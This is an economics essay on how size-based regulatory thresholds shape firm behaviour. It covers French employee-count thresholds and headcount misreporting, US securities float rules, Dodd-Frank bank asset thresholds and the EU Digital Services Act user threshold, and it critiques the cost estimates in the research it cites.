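The likely reason is that the declared figure was the only one outsiders could see. Firms filed it with the commercial courts, which made it public, while unions and employees had no access to the payroll data needed for the legal count. An auditor appointed by the works council could demand those data, but a firm without a council had no such auditor. Askenazy and colleagues describe a firm that set up no profit-sharing plan in 2005, saying it was too small. It later formed a works council, which appointed an auditor in 2009, and some employees went to court. In 2017 France's highest civil court accepted the council auditor's figures for three months, which were 50.31, 50.00 and 50.14 employees. The employer's auditor had calculated 49.98, 49.67 and 49.33.

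Firms can stop misreporting their headcount more easily than they can reverse a decision to stay small, and the bunching below the threshold has been shrinking. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that for every 100 firms declaring 48 or 49 employees, 39 declared 50 or 51 in 2016, and 52 did in 2022. They suggest two possible reasons. The social-security agency has sent firms an official headcount each year since 2018, and a 2019 law delays most of the duties until a firm has been over the threshold for five years.

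### What remains of the estimate

Garicano and colleagues had already argued against misreporting as an explanation in the 2016 version of their paper. False declarations could bring heavy fines or prison, they noted, and France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They added that workers are harder to hide than revenue. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker and had longer working hours, as one would expect if they were making do with fewer people.

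Much of this is less convincing given how the under-reporting worked. An employer with 53 workers listed all of them in the social-security records and falsified only the total on its tax return. Askenazy and colleagues searched the labour inspectorate's reports to the International Labour Organization and found no sign that inspectors checked firm size. The figures per worker are also ambiguous, because an understated headcount inflates them. A firm that employs 53 people and declares 49 will appear to invest 8 percent more per worker than it does. Mikayelyan and colleagues, who used headcounts from the social-security records, found no unusual rise in capital per worker as firms approached 50 employees.

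Garicano and colleagues' better argument rests on the lower line above the threshold. Under-reporting can't explain why there are too few firms with 200 employees, because firms that large aren't reporting 49. Garicano and colleagues say this is why the social-security data gave similar estimates, even though the jump at 50 was less clear there. But the jump was also the best evidence that the law caused the drop. Without it, the lower line could equally mean that the distribution of firm sizes was never quite straight, and a bend of 9 percent would be enough to produce the whole estimate.

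The evidence that firms held back their growth is also weaker in the payroll data. Using tax returns, Garicano and colleagues found that 12 percent of firms with 49 employees declared the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of those with 47. When Askenazy and colleagues measured growth from social-security records, firms declaring 49 employees grew about as much as firms just over the threshold. They also followed firms that actually had 50 to 54 employees, and found that those declaring fewer than 50 grew no more slowly afterwards than the others. However, the under-reporting firms had been growing faster beforehand, so this comparison can't show how the threshold affected them. Research on whether the threshold discourages patenting has also relied on declared headcounts.

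Part of the 3.4 percent counted as waste may be a transfer to workers. Firms declaring 40 to 49 employees made profits of about €6,400 per employee, and firms declaring more made about €5,300, a difference of about €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. They seem to have miscalculated the council budget, which they set at 0.2 percent of payroll and put at €29,000. At the wages they report, it would be about €2,900. Correcting this lowers their total to about €30,000, still more than half the difference. About €20,000 of that is profit-sharing paid to employees. Value added per worker was about the same on both sides of the threshold.

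The estimated cost of 3.4 percent of GDP is probably too high, but nobody has a good replacement. Some employers falsify their headcounts to avoid the duties, so the duties must cost them something. Askenazy and colleagues decline to estimate the cost from this misreporting, partly because a manager who dislikes sharing authority may avoid a works council even if it would not harm the firm.

The social-security data may show a real but less obvious response. Mikayelyan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithmic plot, leaving out firms with 30 to 70 employees. From 2015 to 2022, there were on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicts. If all these surplus firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15 percent more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018. Firms in this range also grew slightly more slowly. Of the firms with 46 to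 49 employees in 2015, 39 percent had reached 50 three years later, while 48 percent of those with 56 to 59 had reached 60.

Some managers may therefore stop expanding well before 49, perhaps because they expect one expansion to lead to another. Firms do not seem to be splitting up to stay below 50, since independent firms near that size were no more likely to belong to a group three years later than the general trend would suggest. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and are careful about its cause. Their caution is justified, because if the true plot bends slightly downwards along its whole length, its middle will lie above a straight line fitted to the two ends, even if the law changes nothing at 50.

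## Growth and innovation near a threshold

Counts of firms by size show how large firms are in a given year, but not how long they stay that size. A firm that limits its growth for years to stay below a threshold may also never start the research that would have given it a new product.

### One payment or one every year

In *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2014) modelled how the French duties affect a firm's growth over time. The French data for 1994 to 2000 contain more than 4,000 cases of firms with exactly 50 employees. If the duties cost money every year, there should be hardly any, since such a firm could save the whole cost by employing one person fewer. Their explanation is that much of the cost comes only once, when a firm first reaches 50. The manager has to learn the rules, pay lawyers and accountants for advice, and find an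 office for the works council. Complying after that may be fairly cheap. A works council is also hard to dismantle, so a firm that shrinks back to 45 employees may still have one.

Economists call such a cost sunk, because the firm can't get it back. Suppose a firm would like to have 54 employees. If being above the threshold costs €5,000 a year, the firm may stop at 49 for as long as its preferred size stays in the fifties. A firm whose preferred size falls from 70 to 54 has the same reason to shrink to 49. If the cost is sunk, however, the firm that used to have 70 employees has already paid it and employs 54, so only firms that have never crossed the threshold have a reason to stay below it.

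Those firms also have a reason to wait that they would not have if the cost were yearly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growing past 49 costs a firm €30,000 once and brings in €6,000 this year. The extra demand is equally likely to vanish or to last, and if it lasts, later years are worth another €60,000. Growing now has an expected profit of 6,000 + 30,000 − 30,000, or €6,000. Waiting a year to see whether the demand lasts gives the firm an even chance of making 60,000 − 30,000, which is worth €15,000, so it waits even though growing now would be profitable.

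In Gourio and Roys's model, a firm's productivity moves up and down at random, and the firm crosses once productivity is high enough. If the firm faced no uncertainty about productivity, it would cross when

πₐ − π_b = (r + λ)F

where πₐ and π_b are its yearly profits above and below the threshold, F is the sunk cost, r is the interest rate and λ is the yearly chance that the firm closes. Delaying for a year saves the interest on F and avoids wasting the money if the firm closes. With uncertainty, the firm holds out for a larger gain than this, and the more volatile its business is, the longer it waits.

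Firms that have already been well above the threshold help distinguish the two kinds of cost in the model. A sunk cost should no longer matter to them, while a yearly cost should still make them bunch. Among all firms, there were 2.4 with 49 employees for every one with 50. Among firms that had previously employed more than 55 people, the ratio was 1.5. The drop was larger, from 2.6 to 1.1, when Gourio and Roys compared firms of 47 to 49 employees with firms of 50 to 52. The model fitted best with a sunk cost of about one year's wages for an average employee, plus a payroll tax of 0.04 percent. A version with only a yearly tax fitted much worse.

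For a firm with 50 employees, the tax comes to 2 percent of one salary a year. At the model's interest and closure rates, the sunk cost is equivalent to about another 8 percent, for a total of about a tenth of a salary. Garicano and colleagues estimate about a fifth of a salary for the same firm, so the two studies are not very far apart near the threshold. At 200 employees, Gourio and Roys's figures give about a sixth of a salary a year, while Garicano and colleagues' give 3.7 salaries. Gourio and Roys fitted their model to the counts of firms with 40 to 59 employees. They suspect that when a model is fitted to all sizes, other bends in the distribution get counted as effects of the law, since the straight line also fits badly for very small and very large firms in countries without such a threshold.

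Their own estimate depends on their assumption about how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows. The sunk cost falls from 1.03 salaries to 0.45 if returns diminish more slowly than in their main version, and rises to 1.46 if returns diminish faster.

False headcounts are a more serious problem, because Gourio and Roys used the tax data too. They report that 34 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 17 percent of firms with 40 and 11 percent of firms with 59. Some of the firms that stayed at 49 had probably grown and declared 49 again. False reporting could also explain the smaller pile-up among firms that had once been above 55, because a firm that has declared 55 employees and set up a works council gains much less by declaring 49 the next year. In the social-security records, growth slows only modestly below 50.

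Gourio and Roys estimate that the duties reduce the whole economy's output only slightly. Abolishing them would raise output by 0.27 percent if the number of firms stayed the same. If that number could change, the gain would shrink to 0.02 or 0.03 percent after deducting the cost of starting firms, because the economy would need fewer new firms once those near the threshold grew. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 employees would achieve about a fifth of the gain from abolition. Applying the duties to every firm would cut output by 2.5 percent.

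### Patents just below 50 employees

These estimates take each firm's productivity as given. If a firm does less research because success would push it over a threshold, the loss could be larger and would build up over time. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen tried to measure this effect in France in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023).

In their model, a firm is a collection of products and each successful innovation adds one. The duties act as a tax τ on the profits of any firm with at least 50 employees. A large firm that adds a product loses a share τ of the profit from it. A firm one product short of the threshold loses far more, because the new product brings all its existing products under the tax as well. If it takes n products to reach the threshold, the reward for that innovation is

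1 − nτ

times what it would be without the tax, instead of 1 − τ. Aghion and colleagues put τ at 2.6 percent, and their other figures imply about 3.5 employees per product, so n is about 14. A firm just below the threshold then loses about 37 percent of its reward for innovating. In the model, innovation varies with the square of the reward, so this firm does roughly 60 percent less of it. Firms above the threshold do only about 5 percent less.

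Among 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007, the share with a patent rises steadily with size, drops just below 50 employees, roughly where expected, and then rises again more slowly. The drop alone isn't strong evidence that the threshold discourages innovation, since firms that stop at 49 employees, or report that they have, might patent less anyway.

Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at what firms did when demand for their goods rose for reasons outside their control. For each of about 20,000 exporting manufacturers, they recorded which products it sold in which countries at the start. They then tracked those countries' imports of each product from everywhere except France. If China began to import more cars, a French firm that already sold cars there had a larger market. They compared these changes in demand with the growth in each firm's patents two years later.

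A 10 percent increase in market size raised patenting by about 1.1 percent on average, and by more in larger firms. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. Their estimated response is below zero, whereas the model predicts only a weaker response, but the estimate is imprecise and the true response could well be zero. The result held when Aghion and colleagues allowed each firm its own trend, and when they accounted for how fast its workforce had been growing.

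The missing patents were mostly minor ones. The weaker response below the threshold appeared only among the 90 percent of patents that later patents cited least. A measure of how far a patent's wording departs from earlier patents in its field gave a similar result. This makes sense, because an improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 52 brings all the duties and little extra business, while an invention that takes it to 90 is worth pursuing despite them. Patents for labour-saving automation did not fall either, presumably because they let a firm produce more without hiring.

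Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French duties reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, which would lower yearly growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The estimated loss is 5.3 percent after accounting for the difference between major and minor innovations. About four-fifths of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less at a given size. This includes all firms above the threshold, most of which have far more than 50 employees, so the total depends mainly on firms far from the threshold, as does Garicano and colleagues' estimate.

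The value of τ comes from how much more slowly patenting rises with size above the threshold than below it. The slope is 1.80 below 45 employees and 1.71 above 50. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.11 for this difference of 0.09, so it could easily be chance. When Aghion and colleagues drew slopes at random from the range implied by these errors, the middle half of the draws gave losses from 1 to 10.5 percent. The result also depends on how productive research spending is, which they took from other studies. Reasonable alternative values give losses of 2.9 or 9.2 percent.

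Patenting could also rise more slowly above 50 employees for a reason unrelated to the law, such as large firms spending more of their research budget on defending existing products. Aghion and colleagues respond that patenting does not flatten at 50 employees in British and American data. A separate calculation, based on how exporting manufacturers responded to demand, gave a loss of 14.4 percent for those firms, close to the 15.2 percent calculated from their patent slopes.

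These studies all use headcounts from tax returns. Aghion and colleagues say this hardly affects their economy-wide estimate, because the estimate compares firms on either side of the threshold and leaves out those just below it. That is fair, but the weak response to demand was found among the firms left out. Misreporting doesn't obviously explain that weak response, since there is no clear reason why a firm with 53 employees that declares 49 would ignore a growing market. Repeating the test with social-security headcounts would help show whether it does.

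### Share values in US securities law

In the United States, several duties of listed companies depend on public float, which is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in the working-paper version of a study of these rules, describe three thresholds:

- From 1992 to 2008, companies with a float below $25 million (and revenue below $25 million) could disclose less about their finances, business and executive pay.
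- From 2002, companies below $75 million did not need an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required of larger ones.
- From 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million could put off some accounting rules and were also exempt from the auditor's check.

Companies bunched below each threshold only while it was in force. Ewens and colleagues found that they did so mainly by replacing shares with debt. For example, a company whose outside shares are worth $85 million could borrow $15 million to buy some of them back, leaving a float of about $70 million. The companies near the thresholds did not change their operations or the percentage that insiders owned. A business can therefore keep growing while the legal measure of its size stays below the threshold.

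Companies lose value by carrying more debt than they would otherwise choose, and that loss can be used to estimate what the rules cost them. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) does this using earlier estimates of what companies lose by having too much or too little debt. It estimates that each of the three sets of rules costs companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of their market value. For a company worth $100 million, that is a total of $1.2 million to $1.8 million over all future years. The estimated total cost for the median listed company is 4.3 percent of market value, or at least 2.3 percent assuming that nothing hindered companies in managing their float. The total ranges from 2.1 to 6.3 percent depending on how the results for companies near the thresholds are extended to the median company.

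Even so, the rules explain little of the fall in the number of companies going public. Columbia Business School's summary of the published study attributes 7.3 percent of the decline to them and points to the growth of private funding as a likelier cause. The rules affected private companies' decisions to list more than listed companies' decisions to leave the stock exchange. Ewens and colleagues think this is because some of the costs come at the start and can't be recovered, so a company considering leaving has already spent the money, much like a French firm that already has a works council.

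*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds no bunching at the $75 million threshold from 1993 to 2002 and a fairly modest amount afterwards, nearly all of it between 2003 and 2009 and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. It acknowledges that bunching alone can't show what the rules cost, but concludes that the burden is probably smaller than many people claim. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If swapping shares for debt is expensive, even modest bunching implies a substantial cost, and Ewens and colleagues also found that the total burden declined some years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. However, their figures depend on an accurate estimate of what the extra debt costs firms.

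### Why some thresholds have little effect

Thresholds in other countries often leave much less trace than the French one. Hsieh and Olken (2014) found little sign of them in the size distributions of firms in India, Indonesia and Mexico. Schivardi and Torrini (2008) found only a modest effect in Italy, where protection against dismissal becomes stricter above 15 employees. These results show that a threshold need not produce bunching like France's, but they don't show that the rules cost firms little, because the size distribution can be smooth even when a duty is costly. Together, the studies suggest several reasons for the difference between countries.

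How much growth a firm will give up depends on what the duty costs relative to its profit. Near a firm's preferred size, the production function that Gourio and Roys use implies approximately

x = √(2f/α)

where x is the largest share of its preferred size that a firm would give up, f is the yearly cost of the duty as a share of profit, and α, which they set at 0.66, describes how quickly returns diminish. If the duty costs 1 percent of profit, firms will give up as much as 17 percent of their preferred size to avoid it. If it costs 0.01 percent, they will give up less than 2 percent. A duty that discourages a firm with 50 employees may therefore make no difference to one with 5,000, unless the duty also grows with the firm.

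Fast-growing firms have less to gain by stopping. In the example of a €5,000 duty, firms stop at 49 if they would otherwise have up to 59 employees. A firm growing at 5 percent a year takes almost four years to get from 49 to 59, so it may spend a long time in the range where stopping is profitable. A firm that doubles every year gets there in about three months. If it stopped at 49 for a year, it would end up 49 employees short of its preferred size and, on the same figures, would be losing €120,000 a year to save €5,000. It might still postpone a few hires until after the day of the count. In Columbia Business School's summary, Ewens similarly says that managing a float takes effort and that a company that wants to grow will cross the line eventually.

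Firms also differ in how precisely they can control the size that the law measures. An employer can usually stop hiring at 49 people, but a company can't set its own share price. To keep its float below $75 million on the measurement date, it may have to aim for $65 million and carry more debt than the threshold alone would require. This makes avoidance more expensive and discourages some companies from trying. Those that do try end up spread over a wider range of sizes, so the bunching is harder to see.

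Enforcing the duty encourages bunching, while checking firms' reported sizes discourages it. If nobody enforces the duty on firms above the threshold, a firm has no reason to stay below it. Aghion and colleagues suggest that France's threshold is unusually visible because France has many inspectors and strong unions. But the false headcounts show that heavy bunching can also occur where the authorities or unions enforce the duty but accept the firm's own figure for its size. If they also check that figure, firms have to actually stay small to avoid the duty, which costs them more than misreporting, so fewer will do it.

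Firms are also more willing to cross a threshold if they can go back. Under the $25 million rule, a US company kept its lighter disclosure duties until it had exceeded the limit two years in a row, so one good year did not bring heavier duties. A French firm that set up a works council after one good year might have to keep it through later bad years. When a duty is permanent, firms with uncertain prospects wait longest to cross the threshold, but once they have crossed, they have no reason to shrink again to escape the duty.

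## Banks at asset thresholds

US banks file a balance sheet with their regulators every quarter, and examiners check it. This makes it harder for a bank to misstate its size than for a French employer to misreport its staff count, so bunching among banks just below a threshold is better evidence that firms actually limited their size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created two thresholds where researchers could look for bunching, at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets.

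### What began at $10 billion and $50 billion

The new regulator for banks above $10 billion was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces nineteen consumer regulations. Its examination manual is 924 pages long, according to Liberty Street Economics. In the yearly stress test, a bank had to forecast its losses and capital under bad economic conditions and publish the results. Alvero and colleagues also list a requirement to have a risk committee with independent directors.

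The cap on debit-card fees reduced banks' income rather than taking up staff time. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop pays a fee to the customer's bank. In 2011 the Federal Reserve capped this fee at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. On a $40 purchase that is 23 cents, about half the previous average. Fed economists estimated that the cap cost these banks a total of about $10 billion a year, even after allowing for increases in other fees.

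A bank that reached $50 billion in assets faced closer supervision by the Fed and stricter rules on how much capital and easily sold assets it had to hold. It also had to write a yearly plan for winding itself up in an orderly way if it failed.

The rules that apply at $10 billion measure size in different ways. The fee cap depends only on a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank with $10.2 billion in the autumn might escape it by selling some bonds to repay debt before the year ends. For the stress test, regulators average the last four quarters. The consumer bureau uses the lowest of the last four quarters, so a bank could stay outside its supervision by dipping below $10 billion once a year. However, banks above $10 billion in June 2011 came under the bureau at once and could leave only after four quarters in a row below that level.

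A banking group can't avoid the act's duties by splitting into several banks of $9 billion each, because the act applies to the group's top company (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021, *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*).

### Waiting below $10 billion

In their 2016 post for Liberty Street Economics, Morgan and Yang looked at all quarterly reports from banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. In roughly the five years before the act, 48 percent of these reports showed less than $10 billion. In the five years after it, 77 percent did. They found no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion.

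Alvero and colleagues found a similar pattern in filings from 2001 to 2019. Before the act, there were 109 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets for every 100 with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards, there were 42 for every 100. They found no such bunching in earlier years or at other round numbers.

Morgan and Yang also counted how often banks crossed the line. Before the act, banks with just under $10 billion in assets crossed and stayed above it for the next four quarters in 25 of 167 cases, or 15 percent. After the act, they did so in 16 of 217 cases, or 7 percent. A bank is counted again for every quarter it spends just below the line, so these are quarterly rates, not the share of banks that ever crossed. If the odds were the same each quarter, the average wait would have been about 20 months before the act and 40 months after. These waits are rough estimates because some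 banks shrank or sold themselves before crossing.

The $10 billion threshold seems to have delayed banks' growth by a year or two much more often than it stopped growth permanently. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion in assets at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016, according to Ballew and colleagues.

The evidence at $50 billion is thinner because there are fewer banks of that size. Morgan and Yang found no systematic evidence either way at $50 billion or $250 billion. Alvero and colleagues, who had data for two more years before Congress relaxed the rules, found bunching below $50 billion.

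### What the bunching implies about cost

Alvero and colleagues estimate that the duties imposed at $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41 percent of its yearly profit. The largest bank that would stay below the threshold to avoid them would otherwise have had about $11 billion. They estimate that the duties imposed at $50 billion cost a further 0.11 percent, and that the largest bank that would stay below that threshold would otherwise have had about $52 billion.

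Banks in their data earn about 1.6 percent of assets a year, so a bank with $50 billion in assets earns about $800 million. The two sets of duties together cost it 0.52 percent of those earnings, or $4.16 million a year, which would pay 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each. For a bank that has just passed $10 billion in assets, the same method gives a cost of about $660,000 a year.

These figures come from working papers, but the version published in 2023 seems to have kept them. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, a Cleveland Fed commentary by Siedlarek and Wang (2026), summarises the 2023 version's estimate as about $4 million a year for a bank just above $50 billion, of which about $1 million is due to the $50 billion threshold.

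Banks report much higher costs. Alvero and colleagues cite a survey by *Bank Director* magazine that put the cost of the act at 9.9 percent of profit, and another by the American Action Forum, a policy group, that put it at 1.8 percent. They suspect that banks exaggerate to win lighter rules. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because banks answering a survey may include the cost of rules that apply to banks of every size, and such rules can't cause bunching.

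Banks' accounts suggest instead that the duties cost almost nothing. Alvero and colleagues compared banks above and below $10 billion, before and after the act, and found that spending on lawyers, auditors, data processing and staff did not rise significantly more at the larger banks. The researchers give two reasons not to trust this result. A bank that expects high compliance costs can avoid them by staying below the line, which leaves banks with lower costs above it. And some costs never appear as expenses, such as the profitable business a bank gives up when it must hold more capital.

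The estimate of 0.41 percent may still be too low, because it is hard to reconcile with the fee cap. The sample of Alvero and colleagues implies total bank assets of about $15 trillion and yearly profits of about $235 billion. Even if every bank in it were above the threshold, 0.41 percent of those profits would be just under $1 billion a year. The Fed economists put the cost of the fee cap alone at about $10 billion, or roughly 4 percent of profits. In the model, a cost of 4 percent would lead a bank to stop at $10 billion even if it would otherwise have grown to almost $14 billion. The observed bunching implies that only banks that would have grown to about $11 billion or less stop there.

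Part of the gap may arise because banks near $10 billion earn less from debit cards, relative to their profits, than the biggest retail banks do. Another likely reason is that growing banks, like growing French firms, have to pass through the sizes just above the threshold, which makes the duties look cheaper than they are. A bank that wants to reach $20 billion in a few years can't practically stay at $10 billion until then unless it buys another bank.

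Congress provided a partial test in 2018 when it relaxed several of the rules. Banks between $10 billion and $250 billion no longer had to run the act's own stress test, but the fee cap stayed. Alvero and colleagues found that the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. Both changes are in the expected direction, but there was only one year of data after the reform. The drop at $10 billion also looks large, since it would be surprising if the relaxed rules had cost a typical bank as much as the fee cap and the consumer bureau together.

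Investors also seem to have expected the Dodd–Frank Act to bring higher net costs for banks above its size thresholds than for those below. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) concluded this from market reactions to news about the act, in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*.

The effects on the wider economy look small. In a simulation of the banking system by Alvero and colleagues, the duties reduced the number of banks by 0.18 percent, lending by 0.065 percent, and the output of firms that depend on bank loans by 0.02 percent. The biggest banks gained market share, although they bore the heaviest duties, because mid-sized banks held back their growth and fewer new banks opened. The duties lowered the value of banks by 0.22 percent. That is about 3 percent of the actual fall in bank values after the financial crisis, a fall that many bankers blamed on the act.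 If the estimate of 0.41 percent is too low, so are these figures. The simulation also leaves out lenders that aren't banks. These lenders could make the loss smaller, since firms can borrow from them instead, or larger, if more lending by less regulated companies makes the financial system more fragile.

### Slowing down, then buying another bank

A bank uses its depositors' money to make loans and buy securities, which make up most of its assets. The simplest way to stay small is to take in fewer deposits, for example by paying less interest on them. Ballew and colleagues found that banks approaching $10 billion in assets did this after the new rules were announced. Their deposits grew more slowly, and they bought fewer securities. They also earned a lower return on their assets while they put off crossing the threshold.

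It is less clear whether borrowers suffered, and the evidence that the threshold made loans scarcer is fairly weak. Bouwman and colleagues found that banks just below the thresholds increased their lending more slowly and charged higher interest on commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues found no change in small-business lending or in two measures of loan interest rates. They note that the earlier paper used syndicated loans (loans that several banks make together), which are concentrated among the largest banks. In the earlier paper, banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets also increased their lending more slowly than smaller banks but faster than larger ones, so the result depends on which banks they are compared with. A bank that only wants to shrink also has good reason to cut securities first, because it can sell a bond without losing a customer.

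Banks that did cross the threshold tended to do so by buying another bank. Ballew and colleagues found that acquisitions increased around the threshold after the act, and that the banks acquired were larger and riskier than those acquired before it. The act was meant to make banks safer, but it may have encouraged some of them to take over riskier ones. However, when they allowed for lasting differences between individual banks, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

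Studies of the same threshold have reached opposite conclusions, partly because banks wait below it and then grow quickly past it. Bouwman and two colleagues found that the threshold slowed growth. In 2020, the same three economists and Bindal concluded that it could encourage growth. Ballew and colleagues argue that each conclusion covers only part of what banks do, since a bank slows its growth until it is ready to cross and then speeds up.

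Marsh and Jacobs (2026) studied a longer period in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, a Kansas City Fed article. They found that some banks near the threshold grew more slowly, while others grew quickly, mostly by merging. They followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 and were still filing reports at the end of 2024. Of these, 61 had crossed $10 billion, and four of the 61 had also crossed $50 billion. The table gives the growth of the median bank in each group, with and without the effect of mergers.

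| Size at the end of 2024 | Yearly growth in assets | Yearly growth excluding mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Still below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Above $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | about 7% |

Without mergers, the 57 banks in the middle row grew barely faster than the banks that stayed small. Over fourteen and a half years, a bank that started with $4 billion would have ended with nearly $16 billion growing at 9.9 percent a year, but with less than $8 billion at 4.6 percent.

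Marsh and Jacobs think that fixed thresholds probably encourage such mergers, as a way to spread the cost of compliance. Their figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Any group of banks that more than doubled in size is likely to include many that bought others, even without a threshold, and the study doesn't compare its figures with those from before the act. Ballew and colleagues do make that comparison, so their evidence is more relevant here, even though it covers a shorter period.

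Bankers described the same plan at the time. Banking Exchange, a trade publication, reported that many banks approaching $10 billion were looking for acquisitions profitable enough to make up for the lost debit-card fees. Bremer Financial, a Minnesota company with $8.92 billion in assets in September 2014, expected to cross the threshold in mid-2015 through ordinary growth and the purchase of Eastwood Bank. Its finance chief said that stress tests could be useful even when regulators didn't require them. If so, a careful bank might have done some of the required work anyway, and crossing would cost it less.

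Inflation also pushes banks towards the threshold. US prices rose by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2024, but the threshold stayed at $10 billion, which by 2024 was worth only about $7 billion in 2010 money. A bank could therefore have crossed it without growing in real terms. Other bank thresholds rise with prices, including the upper limit for a "small bank" under the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires regulators to assess how well banks serve their local communities. That limit is $1.649 billion in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks Get New Size Labels Under Inflation-Boosted CRA Thresholds* (2026). Most banks are still too small to have to decide whether to stay below $10 billion. Marsh and Jacobs report that 95 percent of US banks have $6 billion or less in assets.

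### After the 2019 reform

In 2019, regulators replaced the single set of large-bank rules at $50 billion with rules that become stricter at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The largest banks, whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, form a separate category. The $10 billion threshold stayed, with some changes to the duties it triggers. The reform took effect in 2020, and Siedlarek and Wang compared bank sizes from 2016 to 2023 to see whether the bunching moved.

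After the reform, the bunching moved from just below $50 billion in assets to below $100 billion. Before the reform, about 75 percent of the reports from banks with $40 billion to $60 billion showed less than $50 billion. That share then fell, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. Bank sizes around $100 billion had been fairly evenly spread, but after the reform many more reports showed about $90 billion. Banks may aim that far below the threshold because they can't fully control their deposits, and a large inflow could carry them over it.

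Siedlarek and Wang also found bunching below $250 billion, but less of it. This is consistent with how the rules change at each threshold. A bank that reaches $100 billion faces two new kinds of regulation, a stress test run by the Fed every two years and a set of liquidity requirements. At $250 billion, the changes mostly tighten existing requirements, such as by making the stress test annual. One new requirement at $250 billion is an additional capital buffer that regulators can switch on in good times, but it has cost banks little so far because US regulators have never used it.

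Banks still grew past the thresholds after the reform. Five passed $100 billion, compared with four before the reform, and four passed $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to show whether the new thresholds slowed or encouraged crossing. Bank deposits also grew sharply during the pandemic, when the government sent money to households and businesses, and high inflation then increased the dollar value of bank assets.

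The small number of banks also weakens the evidence of bunching. Siedlarek and Wang plotted quarterly reports, so a single bank that stayed at $90 billion from 2020 to 2023 would appear 16 times. A few banks could produce most of the pattern, and pandemic deposits may have raised some of them from $80 billion to $90 billion regardless of the rules. The result at $50 billion is more convincing, because the bunching shrank when the duties ended and many more banks then crossed. Only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets at any time from 2020 to 2023, which is too few to study bunching near $700 billion.

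Banks were still close to the new thresholds in early 2025. Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted six regional banks just below $100 billion and five within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold. These counts don't show bunching, since smaller banks normally outnumber larger ones and $50 billion is a wide range. Analysts and investors expected mergers among regional banks now that regulators were more willing to approve them. Banks near $10 billion had similarly crossed that threshold by acquisition a decade earlier.

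ABA Banking Journal (2026), published by the American Bankers Association, reports that banking associations asked the Fed to raise the 2019 thresholds in line with inflation and economic growth, and to adjust them automatically from then on. The associations argued that this would give banks more room to grow without mergers.

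## Technology companies facing numerical limits

The heaviest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal and harmful content online, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Platforms count their own users, whereas examiners check a bank's balance sheet. Nvidia faced a different kind of limit when the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. Online platforms and Nvidia are more like AI developers than French manufacturers or banks are, and ChatGPT is itself above the EU threshold.

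### Who counts as a user

Platforms and search engines had to publish their first user numbers by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses these numbers to designate the "very large" services, which then have four months to comply with the extra duties. A designated service must assess and reduce the risks it creates, for example to elections and to children. It must also undergo a yearly independent audit, give approved researchers access to data and keep a public archive of its advertisements, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Commission fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million for breaches of the rules.

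The law leaves a lot of room for argument about who is a user. *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) points out that the Commission can set a binding method of counting but hasn't. The Commission's non-binding guidance counts anyone exposed to content on the service, which can include people without an account. Whether these people are counted can make a large difference. The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, and nobody can tell from these figures how many people made those visits.

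Some companies avoided giving an exact number. In the first round, YouTube declared 401.7 million users and Airbnb 30.6 million, while Spotify said only "less than 45 million", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation to publish*. Pornhub declared 33 million, but ten months later the Commission determined for itself that the number was above 45 million and designated it. Pornhub may have counted too few people, counted them differently from the Commission, or grown in the meantime.

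### Telegram's 41 million

In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram put its EU users at 41 million, 4 million short of the threshold. It added that the number relevant to the law was probably lower still, because only some of its functions count as an online platform (Kroet, 2024, *Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA*). That argument has some basis, since Telegram combines private messages with public channels and the law's platform duties concern content spread to the public. The Commission applied the same distinction to WhatsApp, which it designated in January 2026 because of its public Channels feature (European Commission, 2026, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*).

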